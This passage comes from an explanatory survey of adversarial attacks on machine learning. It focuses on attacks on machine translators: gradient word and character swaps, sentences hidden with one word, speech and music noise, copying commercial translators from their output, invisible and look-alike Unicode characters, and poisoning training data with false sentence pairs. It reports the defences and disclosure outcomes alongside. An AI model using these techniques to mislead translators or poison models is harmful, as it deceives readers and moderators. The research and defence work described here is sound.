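| Jordan's plate patterns | Random shapes | No, unless he selected them by testing | Yes |
| SPAR and *scarecrow* | Optimised pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Wrapped Yaris | Optimised pattern and covered windows | Yes | Yes |
| Damaged cameras, cones on taxis | Obstruction | No | No |

Even if The War Zone is right about the tyres' purpose, they may not count as an attack on machine learning. A missile that compares a picture with stored images may use conventional software rather than a trained model.

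Any estimate of how common these attacks are depends heavily on the definition. Under the narrow definition, none of these cases count as attacks in the wild, because all the optimised patterns in the table come from people who were testing or demonstrating them. The broad definition adds the striped lorries and perhaps the tyres and painted bombers. It also includes nearly all of the 4,353 altered advertisements that Yuan and colleagues found on Chinese platforms. They also searched for optimised advertisements and found none.

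A count under the broad definition also depends on what counts as one incident. The striped lorries could be a single incident, because they belong to one campaign, or one incident per painted vehicle. The narrow definition is hard to apply because a photograph of a pattern seldom shows how someone designed it. The variety of the Russian designs suggests that crews painted them by eye, but outsiders can't rule out that someone first tested a few on a detector.

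## Small changes to text or speech that spoil a translation

An attack on a translator succeeds only if the altered source keeps its meaning for a reader but the translation loses or changes that meaning. If the alteration changes what the source means, the translation should change too, whereas a detector should find a lorry whatever colour it is.

### Why a lower score does not prove an attack

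Suppose the source is "The train to Berlin leaves today at nine", and the translator's output matches the human reference, "Der Zug nach Berlin fährt heute um neun". Its BLEU score is 100. Someone then changes "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in the source, and the translator correctly writes "Hamburg". Compared with the old reference, the new output has seven of eight words right, five of seven word pairs, three of six runs of three words and one of five runs of four. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

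(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

The BLEU score has halved to 50, although the translator made no mistake. Under a common rule, an attack succeeds if BLEU falls below half its original value. If the time had also changed from nine to ten, this correct translation would have counted as a successful attack.

In 2019 Paul Michel and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, which sets the damage to the translation against the change to the source. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, use this version:

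S = 1 + (q₀ − q₁) / q₀ − (1 − s)

Here q₀ is the score of the original translation against a human reference, and q₁ is the score after the attack. The similarity between the original and altered source is s, which is 1 if they are identical. The attack succeeds if S is above 1. If the translation's score falls from 60 to 45 and s is 0.95, S is 1 + 0.25 − 0.05, or 1.2. Changing Berlin to Hamburg in the source changes the translation by a similar amount, so S stays close to 1.

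The measure can be no more reliable than the scores it is calculated from. Merkhofer and colleagues used chrF, which counts the runs of characters two texts share and, like BLEU, does not measure meaning.

### Typing errors and chosen characters

The simplest attack is to misspell words, which requires no access to the translation system. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested artificial errors, such as scrambled letters, and natural misspellings. Systems that process text character by character were highly vulnerable to both.

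Training on text with artificial errors can reduce the problem. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) describes a translator trained this way and tested on natural misspellings, using the same benchmark as Belinkov and Bisk. The training made it much more robust when the test text contained many misspellings.

Random errors often hit characters that make little difference. In 2018 Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published a white-box attack that uses the gradient to choose which characters to change, as Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) explain in *TransFool*. The network represents each character as a list of numbers, e. If g is the gradient of the loss for that list, replacing the character with another one, e′, changes the loss by approximately

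(e′ − e) · g

The dot means that the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For example, let "a" be (1, 0), "o" be (0, 1) and "e" be (1, 1), and let g be (−1, 2). Changing "a" to "o" should raise the loss by 3, and changing it to "e" by 2, so the attacker tries "o". The attacker can rank every possible replacement in the sentence with one gradient calculation. The aim can be to lower the translation's overall quality, remove a particular word or force one in.

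A misspelled text is also easy to spot. Spelling and grammar checkers catch such changes, so many later researchers have replaced whole words instead.

### Replacing words

TransFool, the attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, looks for the altered sentence with the lowest value of

P + 20 × D + 1.8 × F

P is the average log-probability that the translator assigns to the tokens of the correct translation, so lowering it makes the correct translation less likely. D measures how much the new tokens differ in meaning from the old ones. F is a language model's estimate of how unnatural the sentence is. The search works as follows:

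1. The software turns each token into a list of numbers and shifts all the lists slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
2. It replaces each shifted list with the nearest token in the vocabulary. Most positions return to the original token.
3. It translates the new sentence and compares the result with a human reference. If BLEU is still above 40% of its original value, it returns to step 1, up to 500 times.

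The researchers tested TransFool on two freely available translation networks, Marian and mBART50. The table shows how often the BLEU score fell by more than half.

| Translation from English into | Marian (white-box) | mBART50 (white-box) | mBART50 (designed on Marian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 69.4% | 60.7% | 70.2% |
| German | 69.5% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Chinese | 73.8% | 57.5% | 63.3% |

In the white-box tests, the attack changed between 8% and 14% of the tokens. For the last column, the attacker used Marian's gradients but tested an average of 23 to 36 versions of each sentence on mBART50. This worked better than using mBART50's own gradients, so full knowledge of the target was no advantage. The attacker still needed a human translation of every sentence to calculate BLEU.

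Some of these successes resemble the Berlin example. In one, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence that called Oregon the "most eager" to enlist drivers. The French translation named Quebec but left out "most eager". Both changes lower BLEU, but only the omission is an error.

To measure the real errors, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the French output back into English and compared it with the sentence the translator had received. The average similarity was 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for altered ones. The attack therefore made the translations worse, but by less than the halved BLEU scores suggest.

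TransFool also seems to pass the stricter test. In a run that used BLEURT, a neural score, instead of BLEU, translation quality fell 56%, from 0.73 to 0.32, while source similarity was 0.64, giving an S of about 1.2. However, that similarity means the source sentence had changed considerably, and BLEURT scores for English and French may not be directly comparable.

An attacker may prefer to change a translation's tone without reducing its quality, for instance to make a product review sound more favourable abroad. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, replaced words with synonyms and used a sentiment classifier to judge the result. They attacked Facebook's 2019 research models for translating between English and both German and Russian, and needed only the models' output. The share of translations with the sentiment they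 wanted rose by more than 30% for German to English and by less than 20% for Russian to English.

Annotators asked to tell altered source texts from authentic ones were right 49% to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. But there were only three annotators, and they had machine translations into English to help with the German and Russian texts. One altered German sentence has the wrong article ("für die Beschluss"), which a native speaker would probably notice.

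### One word that hides a sentence

Making a translation system omit text can be more useful to an attacker than making it garble the text. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) looked for a single word that, when placed between two sentences, makes the system omit the second, so that only readers of the original see it.

One example inserts the word "Although" into the sentence after a news item about the website of the NSA, a US intelligence agency. The sentence then reads "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone." Marian's French translation leaves that sentence out.

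This white-box attack uses the translator's gradient to find 20 candidate words, and a language model picks the one that sounds most natural. If that word fails, the software tries again, up to 100 times. The researchers added five different sentences to 3,003 pieces of news text.

| Sentence to hide | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it's all fake" | 92% | 70% | 78% |
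| "I planted the bomb" | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| "the secret code is HX532" | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| "the revolution will begin at 6pm" | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| "the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone" | 58% | 14% | 58% |
| Average | 76% | 50% | 71% |

Longer sentences were generally harder to hide, but the scoring rule may make short ones look easier to hide than they were. An attack counted as successful if the new translation was within five token changes of the original translation. "It's all fake" takes only three or four words in French, so a translation that still contained the message could have counted as a success. In the successful cases, BLEU between the two translations averaged 94 or more out of 100, which suggests that most of these translations did leave the message out.

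The paper also doesn't report how often the translation models dropped the second sentence when the chosen word was absent, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the word and how much from the models' tendency to omit text. An older attack, by Eric Wallace and colleagues in 2020, hid the sentences about as often but used much less natural-sounding text.

### Attacking a translator without access to it

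Most of these attackers had the model's internals, a human translation of every sentence, or both. Merkhofer and colleagues, who work at the US research organisation MITRE, tested what an attacker can do with less. Their attack has three steps:

1. A program rewrites a sentence using a list of 2.3 million paraphrases. It produces 1,000 versions in less than a tenth of a second on one ordinary processor.
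2. The attacker runs these versions through a translator that they can use.
3. The program picks the version that best combines a small change to the source with a large change to the translation. If the attacker has no human reference, it measures the change from the translator's own original output.

The team used 1,418 news passages to attack eight freely available systems, four translating English into German, two into Czech and two into Chinese. An attack on a system succeeded if the average S over all the passages was above 1.

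| Translators the attacker could use | Successes with human references | Successes without them |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| One other system | 16 of 56 | 2 of 56 |
| All seven other systems | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

An attacker who can query the target model doesn't need to know its internals or have a reference translation. An attacker with only one substitute model will nearly always fail. With seven substitutes, the attack seems to succeed about half the time, but the successful attacks had very small effects. Without references, the average S for these substitute-based attacks was between 0.97 and 1.02, so the translation suffered at most about 2 percentage points more than the source. With access to the target, S was between 1.04 and 1.20.

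Individual sentences could still be badly mistranslated. When the program inserted a stray "'s" into a long sentence about criticism of *The New York Times*, one system translated the whole sentence into German as a statement that the *Times* was an American actress. A publisher would notice that error at once. In another case, the program changed "Thursday" to "Today (thursday)" and the German translation said "Saturday", which a reader could easily believe.

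Because chrF tends to give lower values for Chinese than for English, the team put the scores on a common scale. With this correction, only 2 of the 56 attacks through a single substitute counted as successes, compared with 9 without it. Seq2Sick, an older method that the team ran for comparison, succeeded on only one of the eight systems, even when it could query the target.

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion for English to Russian. They ran several kinds of attack on Marian and mBART50 at different strengths and compared the change in the source text with the change in the translation. The two grew roughly in proportion, as one would expect if the models were faithfully translating a distorted text.

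Simple character errors worked better than the gradient attack when measured by chrF, which compares spelling. They changed the translation by 0.25 more than the source, compared with 0.13 for the gradient attack. The difference was −0.01 for both when measured by BERTScore, which compares meaning. Some of the character errors were also extreme. One altered sentence began "arCs egt myna emro ielsm", and the translator copied it almost unchanged, so this example is weak evidence of a translation failure.

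Burnyshev and colleagues did not test TransFool, so their results don't rule out that a better search method could damage a translation out of proportion to the change in the source text. But their results and MITRE's test suggest that many published success rates would be lower if researchers subtracted the change in the source.

### Newer translators and difficult text

Small errors still slightly affect dedicated translation networks. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025), Issam, Semerci and colleagues put one wrong article, preposition or noun ending into each sentence of European Parliament speeches and tested four models, including mBART50, on the result. For English to Spanish, an error typically lowered a model's score on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, by about one point from an original 76 to 79.

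Further training on such errors removed most of the loss. For one model, M2M100, the drop caused by article errors shrank from 1.15 points to 0.03. The researchers also found that the networks' early layers increasingly distinguish the wrong word from correct ones. The network then moves its internal representation of the word closer to that of the correct form, which may help explain why random small errors do so little harm.

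Large language models are not immune either. Issam and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which such models did worse on artificially corrupted text.

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) tested current models on text designed to be hard to translate. They wanted to build a harder benchmark because the best models now score almost the same on the usual ones. Their software changes a text word by word, following the gradient of a separate model that predicts translation difficulty, and needs no access to the model being tested.

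They translated 200 of these texts into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. The average score on xCOMET, which rates translation quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The drop was 0.13 for NLLB, an older dedicated translation network, and only a little smaller for two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.11) and the openly available language model TranslateGemma (0.09).

However, these do not count as attacks if an attack must preserve the meaning of the original text. In one case, the alteration turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report" into a sentence about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market. People also rated the grammar of the altered English texts at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals. Their ratings of NLLB's translations fell much less, from 3.8 to 3.4, and the margins of error overlap.

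A milder version of the method changed only one to three words and lowered xCOMET to 0.86. Asking a language model to make the text harder by replacing two words lowered the score just as much, so using the gradient gave no advantage there. Neither Issam's nor Kalikman's group measured how well a language model translates text with ordinary typing errors. Language models may also follow instructions hidden in the text they are translating.

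### Altered speech and music

An attacker has more freedom with sound than with text because sound, like an image, can be changed by tiny amounts. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a white-box attack to try to make speech translators produce an insult of the attacker's choice, such as "Are you insane?". They targeted Meta's Seamless models and Nvidia's Canary, which translate speech in one language directly into text in another.

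One version adds computed noise between 1 and 4 kHz to a recording. The software adjusts the noise to make the translator assign a high probability to each token of the insult. The researchers tested 60 cases, pairing 12 recordings in six languages with five target phrases. At the default noise strength, the largest standard Seamless model produced an English sentence with the chosen meaning in 52 cases. It did so in 59 with stronger noise and in 32 with much weaker noise.

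Noise computed only for English output often failed when the listener chose another language. For Italian, it worked in 14 of 60 cases. When the researchers computed the noise for English, Mandarin, German and French together, it worked in 53 cases for Italian, although Italian was not among the four.

The paper's own measurements suggest that listeners can hear the noise, although the paper calls it imperceptible. At the default strength, the recordings scored about 1.4 on PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from roughly 1 to 4.5. In a test with 20 listeners, most of the noise did not significantly affect how they perceived the content of the speech. A listener would therefore probably understand the speaker but notice that something was wrong with the sound.

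The other version of the attack uses music instead of speech. Seamless and Canary tend to translate pure music into sentences, so the researchers adjusted the inputs to a music generator until its music "translated" into the chosen phrase. When they fed the music directly to the largest standard Seamless model, the attack worked for 9 of 10 phrases in English and for 6 to 10 of the 10 in each of five other languages.

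Liu and colleagues also played the music through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone and a phone. They had prepared for this by simulating echoes, background speech and noise when computing the music. The attack worked in 25 to 47 of 60 trials, depending on the translator, the recording device and the output language, and in 56% of all 1,200 trials.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The loudspeaker and microphone were 50 centimetres apart in a room of about 4.4 by 2.4 metres, and the paper doesn't mention anyone speaking during the test. At a conference, the music would have to compete with a speaker's voice, which is usually much closer to the microphone. Each set of 60 trials repeated only six pieces of music, so a result of 30 out of 60 could mean that three pieces always worked and three never did. The researchers did not play the altered speech through a loudspeaker.

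Ordinary audio processing weakens the attack. The table shows how processing the sound before translation affected the 52 successful attacks that used altered speech and the 9 that used music.

| Processing | Altered speech | Music |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
| Added noise | 45 of 60 | 7 of 10 |
| Removing sound above 6 kHz | 35 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| MP3 compression | 27 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
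| Lower sampling rate (12 kHz) | 21 of 60 | 4 of 10 |
| Coarser volume steps (8-bit) | 12 of 60 | 4 of 10 |

The processing often removed the insult but did not restore the correct translation. Even with 8-bit sound, the average similarity between the output and what the speaker said was only 0.14 out of 1. This defence would usually stop an attacker from inserting particular words into the translation, but not from making it useless.

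## Copied models and invisible characters against commercial translators

Google, Microsoft and other companies that sell machine translation keep their models private, so an attacker can't compute gradients on them. Two research teams still attacked these services. One team sent the services millions of sentences, trained copies of their models on the translations, and designed attacks on the copies. The other team did much less work. It inserted characters that readers don't notice but translation software processes, and anyone can do this in a web browser.

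### Copying a translator from its answers

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing Translator and the service of the translation company Systran. They worked in five steps:

1. They took about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection.
2. They sent every sentence to each service and saved the German translations.
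3. They trained a separate network for each service to produce the same translations.
4. They used the gradients of these copies to design attacks.
5. They sent the finished attacks to the real services.

The attack is therefore a white-box attack on the copy and a transfer attack on the service. The team also copied Google's Nepali-to-English translator, using about 2.1 million sentences.

The English sentences contain 641 million characters. At the official prices in 2020, translating them would have cost $12,803 with Google and $6,000 with Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a program could instead collect the translations from a service's free web page for about $10. They assumed that each sentence would take five seconds, or 6,207 hours in all, on a computer rented for $0.0016 an hour. One computer would need more than eight months, but a hundred could finish in under three days.

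The $10 estimate holds only if the service doesn't limit free queries, and many didn't at the time. It also leaves out the cost of training the copies, which the team did on TPU v3-8 machines, Google's specialised hardware for machine learning. The attacks needed only one GTX 1080, a graphics card made for computer games, and most ran in a few minutes.

The copies translated nearly as well as the originals, scoring 0.2 to 0.5 BLEU points lower on news text and 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on transcripts of talks. The Nepali copy scored 22.0, against 22.1 for Google. In the researchers' trial on their own models, copying worked nearly as well when the copy had a different network design and was trained on a different kind of text, as long as it had three times as many sentences. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the service built its model.

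### Which errors carried over to the real services

Like the character attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the search uses the gradient to estimate which replacements will help. The estimate is often wrong, so the search then tests the 50 most promising tokens at each position. Wallace and colleagues used this search to produce four kinds of error.

In a targeted flip, the attacker changes a few words so that one word of the translation becomes a specific wrong word. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help from someone in dangerous heat made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C, which is comfortable.

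The second kind, which the researchers call malicious nonsense, is garbled source text that still produces a fluent and offensive translation. Google translated one string of broken words into a German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country".

The team tested both the flips and the nonsense on 200 news sentences. Each flip was an attempt to turn a German word into its opposite. For the nonsense, the software garbled as much of an ordinary sentence as it could without changing the translation.

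| Service | Flips that worked on the copy | Share of these that worked on the service | Nonsense that worked on the copy | Share of these that worked on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Of all the sentences, including those for which the attack failed on the copy, flips succeeded on the real service for about 19% with Google, 10% with Bing and 18% with Systran.

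Some of these flips may not be translation errors, because the software could change the meaning of the source as long as it didn't insert the opposite word or its synonyms. In one demonstration on a freely available model, it changed "I am sad" to "I am lee", which the model translated as "I am glad". That translation is wrong, but "I am lee" doesn't mean "I am sad" either. The "nonsense" inputs were also less garbled than that name suggests, since the software changed only 29% to 37% of the tokens.

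The other two kinds of error come from a fixed phrase that the attacker can add to any text. The software finds this phrase by averaging the gradient over many sentences. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of English sentences made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between the two. Adding seven random tokens instead left the score at about 60.

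The last phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and whatever followed it. This worked for 76 of 100 texts, each combining one of ten harmless openings with one of ten secret messages, such as "the revolution begins at 6pm". The paper reports no comparison with random tokens for this attack. A person reading the source would notice the phrase, because it was a jumble of German and English fragments.

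The copies improved the transfer rate, but attacks could transfer without them. Wallace and colleagues also designed attacks using a model they had trained on public data, without querying any service. These worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks designed on the copy. An attacker who can try more attacks may therefore find that copying isn't worth the effort.

### Protecting a model from copying

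Wallace and colleagues proposed that a service sometimes return a translation other than its first choice. For each request, the software generates 100 alternatives and discards those that differ too much from the first choice. From the rest, it picks the one that would most mislead the training of a copy.

The researchers tested this on their own German-to-English models. In one setting, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7, but it also lowered the service's own score from 34.6 to 33.8. This widened the gap between them from 0.1 to 1.1 points, but every customer would get slightly worse translations and the company would pay for the extra computation.

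The defence also reduced the share of nonsense attacks that transferred, from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on how far the returned translation could differ from the first choice. It was unlikely to reduce the rate to zero, because 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the same data.

Simpler measures might help more. A company can limit free queries, which slows copying, and use a language model to flag ungrammatical source text before translation. The grammar check would catch much of the nonsense text, but probably not the change from 100°F to 102°F.

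### Characters that readers don't see

Computers store text as a series of numbers. Unicode, the standard that most software uses, had assigned numbers to 143,859 characters by 2021, and different series of numbers can look the same on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to attack translators and other text systems in four ways:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
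- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, have the same shape as another character. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different number.
- Reordering characters make the screen show text in a different order from the stored one. Unicode includes them so that people can mix Arabic or Hebrew with English.
- Deletion characters, such as the backspace, can remove an extra letter from the display while leaving it in the stored text.

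The simplest of these attacks needs no computation. In 2021 Google Translate rendered the English word "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal". Replacing one "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changed the output to the Russian word for "father".

Reordering characters can change a translation without making it look broken. In one example, an English reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321. An invisible character in front of them reverses their order on the screen. The French translation gives the number as 4321. The model translated the stored text correctly, so neither its confidence nor the fluency of the French would reveal a problem.

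Deletions are harder to use because most programs don't copy deleted letters to the clipboard. The attacker usually has to send the stored text directly to the service.

### Why one character can spoil a sentence

The damage begins before the text reaches the network, when the software splits it into tokens. Zero-width characters were missing from many models' vocabularies at the time, so the software replaced each one with a token meaning "unknown". If the character was inside a word, it also split the word in two. A look-alike has a similar effect, because "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter no longer matches the usual tokens. Reordering characters also cause the network to receive the other letters in the wrong order.

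Boucher and colleagues give an example from a freely available English-to-French network made by Facebook. The slashes in the table mark where they inserted invisible characters, and the English translations of the output are approximate.

| Invisible characters | Source text | Meaning of the French output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | And I think about my father. | And I think about my father. | 100 |
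| 1 | And I think a/bout my father. | And I think it's the end of the line for my father. | 19.3 |
| 2 | And I think/ about my fat/her. | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him. | 12.4 |
| 3 | An/d I thi/nk about my f/ather. | One person's soul must not be confused with another's. | 1.9 |
| 5 | And/ I thi/nk/ /about my fathe/r. | "And" repeated dozens of times | 0.9 |

The first two errors show how the split affects the meaning. "Bout" is a French word for "end", and it appears unchanged in the first wrong translation. In the second, the network apparently translated "fat" as a separate word. With five characters, the output is no longer a sentence.

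This example also scores high on S, the stricter measure from Michel and colleagues. A reader sees no change in the source, so nothing is subtracted for altering it, and with one invisible character S is 1 + (100 − 19.3)/100, or about 1.8. The paraphrase attacks by Merkhofer and colleagues reached 1.20 at best, though that is an average over many texts, scored with chrF.

Boucher's team searched for the most damaging positions using only the translator's output. Their program starts with 32 random placements and translates the sentence with each. It then combines and varies the placements for up to ten rounds, keeping those that change the translation most. This takes a few hundred translations per sentence, which would cost about 35 cents for a 50-character sentence at Google's 2020 price. The 4.5 million queries that Wallace's team used to copy one service would be enough to attack more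 than 12,000 sentences this way.

The researchers ran the search on 500 sentences for Facebook's model, and each sentence took about seven minutes on average. All four kinds of character lowered the translation quality, and adding more characters lowered it further. The team also used the characters to slow the model down, at least doubling its processing time. Someone who sent many such texts at once might be able to overload a service.

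The test on commercial products was much smaller because the services charge for queries. It covered only 20 sentences on Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator, with three rounds of search instead of ten. BLEU scores fell on both services. Texts designed for one service also considerably damaged the other's translations, probably because the characters exploit how the software prepares text, which differs less between companies than what their networks have learned.

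Twenty sentences are enough to show that the services were vulnerable, but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed. The researchers also looked for the most damaging placement each time, so the results don't measure how much a randomly placed character would harm a translation.

Other researchers have used the method independently. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied it to models that check claims against evidence. The search often changed names and main verbs, which effectively hid the most important words from the model.

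The attack now takes very little skill. TextAttack, a free toolkit for testing language software, includes it as a ready-made recipe. Boucher and colleagues run a website with one tool that adds hidden characters to any text a visitor enters and another that detects them.

### Cleaning the input, and what it breaks

A company can prevent most of these attacks by cleaning the text before it reaches the model. A short program can do this almost instantly, and the model needs no retraining. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the program delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes with the usual letters, put reordered text into the order a reader sees, and either carry out deletions or warn about them.

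One of their tests suggests this can work. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector of abusive comments, and the researchers think its tokeniser probably ignores them. The other three kinds of attack made the detector miss up to 75% of abusive comments.

However, some languages need invisible characters. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to separate parts of a word, so deleting it produces a misspelling. Several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control the shapes of letters. Many emoji also depend on them, such as the family emoji, which consists of several people linked by zero-width joiners and splits into separate figures without them. A translator with customers in many languages therefore can't delete every invisible character, but it could keep them where a script needs them or train the model to handle them. A filter that covers only the best-known ones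 would also miss others, since *Fall of Giants* (2021), an early study of this kind of attack, lists 24 that an attacker could use.

Look-alike characters are the hardest to clean up. Replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a" would ruin Russian text. A program can look for words that mix alphabets, but some of these words are legitimate, such as a foreign brand name with a Russian ending. It would also miss a word whose letters all come from the wrong alphabet.

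*Data interference* (2025) describes the four forms of normalisation, Unicode's method for making text consistent. Two only unify different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The other two also replace variants of a character with the plain version, which can change the meaning by turning "10²" into "102". None of the four changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one or removes a zero-width space, so normalisation alone would not have stopped these attacks.

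A more thorough defence is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person would see. In Boucher and colleagues' test, this blocked every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters and most that used look-alike characters. But it lowered BLEU by 6.2% on ordinary text, because the recognition software sometimes misread letters.

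### How the companies responded

Wallace and colleagues told Google, Microsoft and Systran about their attacks, gave them the proposed defence, and deleted their copies of the models. There appears to be no public record of how the companies responded. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, lists the attack as a research case study, not as an attack by criminals.

More is known about how companies responded to hidden characters. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, writes that the affected companies had made "virtually no changes" more than two years after his team contacted them. The exception was Google Translate, which seemed to have become robust to look-alike and invisible characters, though not to reordering. He finished this account in December 2023 and gives no figures for the retest.

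Companies responded very differently when the team reported a similar attack on source code, in which characters that reorder the displayed text make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code a computer processes. The report led to patches for dozens of programming tools after a 99-day disclosure period. Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference, including that retraining a model takes time and money, and that a company's security staff and machine-learning staff may each expect the other to fix the problem. Retraining doesn't explain why companies fail to do basic cleaning of the input, though, since they can do that before the text reaches the model.

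Cleaning could also be uneven within one company. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed that hidden characters can manipulate search results on Google and Bing. Boucher reports that Google handled two common zero-width characters almost perfectly, but a third, the zero-width space, hid every altered page from ordinary searches. Bing seemed to have little protection against any of the three.

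### Would the attacks work on today's translators?

No published study appears to have repeated either attack on current translation services. The exact texts from 2020 and 2021 probably no longer work, because Google has since moved some of its translation to Gemini, but the underlying weaknesses may have lasted longer.

The closest thing to a repeat of Wallace's work is *Translate your gibberish* (2023), which attacked Google, DeepL and Yandex in both directions between Russian and English. Nonsense input led to wrong or offensive translations, and the services did not translate some phrases that seemed harmless. This kind of error still occurred three years after Wallace's work, and an attacker could find it without first copying a model, because the search used only the services' output. But this study also predates Google Translate's move to Gemini.

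Some evidence on hidden characters comes from language models. Many current models have no "unknown" token. Their software instead breaks a rare character into smaller units that the model can still learn from. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters and restore the originals, but failed on others, including a variant of the digit 7 that people can read easily. In a translation, a misread digit could change a price or a date without making the sentence sound odd.

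Language models don't always ignore invisible characters either. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading models on text written entirely in them. OpenAI's models were better at decoding one encoding scheme and Anthropic's at another, so the same hidden text may affect one company's translator but not another's.

Older types of model are still vulnerable, but a long text may need more than one or two changes. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike characters on a detector of AI-written text. With an average of about 15 replacements per text, 13% of the texts escaped detection. With 60 replacements, 41% escaped, and further replacements made no difference. A detector can still classify a text from its intact words, but a translator has to translate the damaged word itself.

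### Hidden characters in real attacks

Criminals have used hidden characters for years, but there is no documented case of anyone using them to mislead a translator. According to *Fall of Giants*, the security company Avanan found in late 2018 that phishers were putting zero-width characters into web links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. Boucher and colleagues cite a discussion from the same year among developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin, who had found such characters in sextortion emails, in which a blackmailer threatens to reveal sexual material about the recipient.

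These attacks on text filters took place in the wild, but they may not all be attacks on machine learning. A filter that has no trained model and only compares links with a list of known phishing sites will also miss a link with an extra character in it. Other well-known tricks deceive people instead of software. In 2000, scammers registered "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", to steal passwords.

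Boucher and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why someone might attack a translator. A government wants to incite violence on a social network whose moderators don't speak the local language. Hidden characters could spoil the moderators' translation while local readers see nothing unusual.

Such a campaign would be easier to find than an optimised image, because the characters stay in the stored text and a simple search can count them. A social network could check how often they appear in posts that its moderators had to translate, but no company appears to have published such a count. The characters alone would not prove an attack, since people also copy them by accident from web pages and PDF files. Stronger evidence would be many posts from related accounts with hidden characters inside the words moderators look for.

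## Planting false translations in training data

A poisoning attack can make a translation system mistranslate a chosen name or phrase for all its users, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with each text.

### Where translators get their examples

A translation network learns mainly from parallel data, which is sentences paired with their translations. Developers gather millions of these pairs from the web using a program called a data miner, which finds pages that exist in two languages, matches their sentences, and discards pairs that look like poor translations. Anyone can therefore publish a bilingual page containing false pairs, which the miner may collect.

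Good parallel text is scarce, so developers also use text in a single language. To train a German-to-English translator, they have another model translate English sentences into German. The new network then learns to turn that German back into the original English. This method, called back-translation, lets an outsider try to influence the translator by planting only English text.

Many developers train a model first on a large general collection of data and then on a smaller, more specialised one, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker might reach the data for either stage. Some public services have also accepted corrections from their users.

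### False sentence pairs on bilingual pages

In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues from the University of Melbourne and Facebook tried to make a German-to-English translator translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees" and the German for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant". They took genuine sentence pairs and changed only those words in the English.

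The researchers tested whether such pairs would get past a data miner by downloading 48 news articles in German and English from the UN Refugee Agency's website and inserting one false pair into each. They then ran Bitextor, the miner behind one of the largest public collections of parallel text, on the altered articles. Across three trials with sentences of different lengths, 35.2% of the false pairs passed, compared with 42.3% of the same pairs without the false wording. The miner rejected many pairs, but seldom because of the false wording. The researchers used their own copies of the pages, so the test doesn't show how often a crawler would find such a page or a developer would use it.

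The researchers then trained translation systems on about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcripts of talks, after removing any correct translations of the two phrases. With 16 false pairs, one of the attacks succeeded in more than 60% of test sentences. With 32, both succeeded in at least 65%.

Correct examples make the attack harder. When the training data included 16 correct translations of "immigrant", the attacker needed twice as many false pairs to reach 80% success. The number of examples also matters, not just the ratio of false to correct ones. When the training data included equal numbers of both, the attack succeeded more often as those numbers grew.

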